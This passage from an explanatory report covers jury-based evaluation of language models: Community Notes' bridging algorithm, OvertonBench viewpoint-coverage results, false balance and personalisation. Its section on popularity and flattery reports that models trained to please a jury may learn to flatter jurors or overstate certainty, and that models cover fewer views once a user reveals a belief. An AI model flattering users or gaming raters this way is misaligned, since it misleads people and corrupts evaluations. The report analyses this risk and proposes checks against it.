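Community Notes uses a similar idea on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach known as bridging.

Suppose 20 people rate two notes. Sixteen of them are on one side of politics and four are on the other.

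| | Larger side | Smaller side | Helpful votes overall | Average of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 80% | 50% |
| Note B | 11 of 16 | 3 of 4 | 70% | 72% |

Note A has more support overall, but Note B has support from both sides and would win under bridging.

In practice, X doesn't ask people which side they are on. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains that the main scoring program works this out from past ratings. It predicts person u's rating of note n as

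μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub>f<sub>n</sub>

Here μ is the overall average and i<sub>u</sub> is how generous the person usually is. The numbers f<sub>u</sub> and f<sub>n</sub> place the person and the note on the main line of disagreement among raters, so their product is positive if they are on the same side. The term i<sub>n</sub> is the note's helpfulness after allowing for who rated it. The one-sided support for Note A mostly affects f<sub>n</sub>, and only support from both sides raises i<sub>n</sub>. A note needs an i<sub>n</sub> of at least 0.40 and an f<sub>n</sub> between −0.5 and 0.5, and must also pass several smaller checks.

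To avoid overrating notes with few ratings, the program scores each note as if it had about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. A note whose real ratings justify a score of 0.5 needs 36 of them before its official score reaches 0.40 (0.5 × 36/45).

The published notes are generally good. According to research that Laprevotte cites, notes reduce reposts of misleading posts by 45% to 62%, and medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate. But X publishes only 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the original post, by which time most people who will see the post already have. Meta adopted X's published algorithm in 2025 and reports publishing 6% of proposed notes. It concluded that the system it piloted was too slow and too easy to manipulate to be expanded to more countries.

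*Community Notes* (2025) mentions a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation never appeared because they didn't get enough agreement. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) and *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) both cite research suggesting that bridging does worst on the most polarising subjects. We would expect this if each side tends to reject corrections to its own claims.

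Many notes go unpublished because they stop receiving ratings, not only because raters disagree. Laprevotte rebuilt the scoring program and found about 530,000 unpublished notes that failed only the 0.40 test. About a third of them would eventually pass if future ratings resembled the ones they already had. Of the older notes in that third, 44% received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

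Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for several notes that X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule added 35,945 notes. Raters sampled from the population liked them about as much as the notes that only X's rule had published. But the proposed rule missed about a quarter of the notes that X published, and it was typically less than an hour faster on those that both rules published.

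Bridging can also fail if people cooperate to beat it. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, coordinated groups making up 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes. Other research found that accounts could pretend to come from opposite sides. A benchmark with a selected jury is less vulnerable to this because only people its makers choose can rate.

### Accepting a reply and finding your view in it

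People might all accept a statement that leaves out what they care about most, as the person who wanted lower speed limits may have done. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish finding one broadly acceptable response from representing the range of people's views. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents OvertonBench, a test of how well that range is represented, first released in December 2025.

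They recruited 1,208 people, chosen to resemble the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three of 60 questions, of which 15 were political and 45 were about values and everyday life. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other people's written views, and rated how well replies from eight language models represented their perspective. The researchers grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A reply covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4 out of 5, and its score is

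viewpoints covered / all viewpoints

Gun control, for example, had six viewpoints. A reply that covered only the most popular view, held by 61% of people, and a mixed position, held by 5%, would score 2/6, or 0.33. A weighted score, which counts people instead of viewpoints, would give this reply about 0.66.

This is close to a jury benchmark, since about 60 people rated the same eight replies to each question and a stated rule combined their ratings. The main difference from the juries described earlier is that participants rated how well a reply represented them, not how good it was. Someone could feel fully represented by a reply and still find it badly written or useless.

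The eight models' average score, adjusted for differences between questions, was 0.39. DeepSeek V3 scored highest at 0.417 and Gemma 3-27B lowest at 0.350. The score was still only 0.69 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it.

Which model did best depended on the questions.

| Model | All 60 questions | Political questions | Values and everyday life |
|---|---|---|---|
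| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.350 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

Of the eight models, OpenAI's o4-mini was the best on politics and DeepSeek V3 was the worst. A developer who tested only one kind of question could easily pick the wrong model for the other kind.

The low scores partly reflect how the test counts viewpoints. On a question about gay conversion therapy, the grouping method found 13 viewpoints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of them and scored 0.15, even though 82% of the participants held one of those two. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 61 people, which would leave one person for each of the other 11 viewpoints. Failing to satisfy those 11 people is weak grounds for calling a reply unrepresentative.

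The weighted scores don't have this problem, but they are still low, averaging 0.48. A reply that represented only the largest group on every question would score 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 did better. So the models often failed to represent even the most common view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups may be noisier, since people who share a view can disagree about whether a reply expresses it.

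They also compared their scores with an earlier study in which people judged models' political slant. Across seven models, the ones that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. With so few models, a correlation that size could easily arise by chance. The pattern is plausible, though, because a cautious, centrist reply can look neutral by leaving out everyone's strongest views.

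### Later results on coverage

Repeating the human study for every new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also built an automated version. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a participant's written view and ratings of other models' replies, then predicts how the participant would rate a new one. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging the participant's other ratings gave an error of 0.70, so the language model was only slightly more accurate.

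The reported average correlation of 0.88 between the automated and human rankings of models greatly overstates their agreement. Each comparison used predicted ratings for one model and human ratings for the other seven, so putting that one model in a random position would already give an average correlation of about 0.84. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. The biggest error was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came seventh on the political questions with human ratings and would have come first with predicted ones.

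On the political questions, the automated version scored Grok-4 at 0.35, GPT-5.1 at 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro at 0.19. The predictions reproduced the human ranking poorly, so these scores are weak evidence that the models differ. The newest of these models came out in November 2025, so the scores may not reflect what current models can do.

Training can make models mention more viewpoints. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded small models for covering a list of reference viewpoints without repeating themselves. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 27.2 before training, when asked for several perspectives, and 46.7 after training, without being asked. A language model wrote the reference viewpoints, people reviewed them, and a program checked whether the replies expressed them, so the result doesn't show that anybody felt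 better represented.

Automatic counts of viewpoints can be wrong. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,810 arguments about 100 controversial topics and found that the models tended to overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints. They also misread arguments that concede a point to the other side. Both mistakes would matter in a coverage test, since a balanced reply often consists of such concessions.

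### Bland compromises and false balance

A common worry is that replies written to satisfy everyone will be bland, but the evidence so far is mixed. Outside raters found the Habermas Machine's statements more informative than the human mediators', and people noticed when Bakker and colleagues' model had left out their opinions. However, the speed-limit statement called for enforcement and education without answering the main question.

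*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that training a system to maximise consensus may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas never said discussion should be structured to end in agreement. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, even if it doesn't fully match their own view.

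Jury scoring doesn't have to favour vague compromises, because jurors can give them low scores. The risk that it will is greatest if the evaluation's makers ask jurors only whether they agree with a reply and use a high inequality aversion, since a reply with no definite content gives nobody much to reject. Asking the same jurors whether the reply is useful and whether it represents their view would expose many of these compromises. The makers would then need to choose a rule for combining the three answers or report them separately.

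Asking for representation creates the opposite risk. A reply about vaccines and autism could cover more viewpoints by presenting a refuted claim as one side of a debate. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem of false balance and suggest including how much support or certainty each answer has, though they noted in 2024 that language models were not good at this. Wu and Bodhwani add that variety is not a goal in itself, since a model can produce many different views that nobody holds. They also say a narrow range is right when people strongly agree.

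OvertonBench mostly avoids false balance by using questions about values. But it also includes "Are there aliens?" and a request for a conspiracy theory that is likely to be true. A reply to such questions can score higher by representing beliefs that have little evidence. It would be safer to remove factual questions from a coverage test, or to count only viewpoints compatible with the evidence.

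### Popularity and flattery

Neither system for writing group statements checks facts. Bakker and colleagues warn that their model's statements could contain false information, and Tessler and colleagues say that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. If all five members of a group believe the same myth, a statement that repeats it could get unanimous support.

Community Notes is the best evidence that agreement across a divide can go together with accuracy. But its notes regularly cite good sources that raters can check before voting, so part of the 98% accuracy on vaccines may come from those sources and not from the scoring rule. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025) warns that contributors can still favour popularity over truth. The 74% figure is a bigger problem for a benchmark. X can leave a post without a note, but a benchmark has to score every reply, and it would mark down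 many accurate ones if it treated a lack of agreement as a sign of poor quality. This is another reason to check facts before the jury votes.

Training a model to score well with a jury may also teach it to flatter the jurors. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that language models covered fewer viewpoints after a user revealed their own belief. A divided jury gives some protection, because a reply that flatters one side will usually lose points with the other, but it doesn't protect against traits that all the jurors like. For example, Sorensen and colleagues mention evidence that people prefer assertive replies, so a model could gain points with every juror by sounding more certain than it should.

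Developers can reduce the problem by not telling the model who the jurors are and by testing it on jurors whose ratings weren't used in training. If a model scores much better with the jurors it was trained on than with similar new ones, it has probably learned their particular tastes. This comparison wouldn't reveal a preference for confident replies that both groups share, so developers would also have to check whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

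### Personalised answers instead of a jury

If people disagree about the best reply, a developer could give each of them a different one instead of combining their scores. This is clearly the right approach for the café name. It also works for many requests about tone, length and humour, where a reply that suits one person doesn't make anyone else worse off.

Personalisation works less well when a reply affects other people. Someone who wants to poison a neighbour might be pleased with a detailed answer about cleaning products, but that answer could harm the neighbour. Personalisation also can't replace a shared decision. Giving five people their own essays on the voting age doesn't settle which single voting age their country should have.

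Even on political questions that a user is just curious about, personalisation can hide what other people think. A model that gives each user the answer they already prefer would satisfy everybody and might never mention an opposing argument. Wu and Bodhwani make the related point that predicting one person's preferences accurately doesn't show that a system represents disagreement in a population.

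Someone must also decide how far personalisation may go. Sorensen and colleagues say that developers may want to rule out some perspectives, such as hateful ones, and warn that steering a model towards a broad group can produce stereotypes. A jury could help set those limits and choose the default reply for people who haven't stated a preference. Within those limits, users could overrule the jury on matters that affect only themselves.
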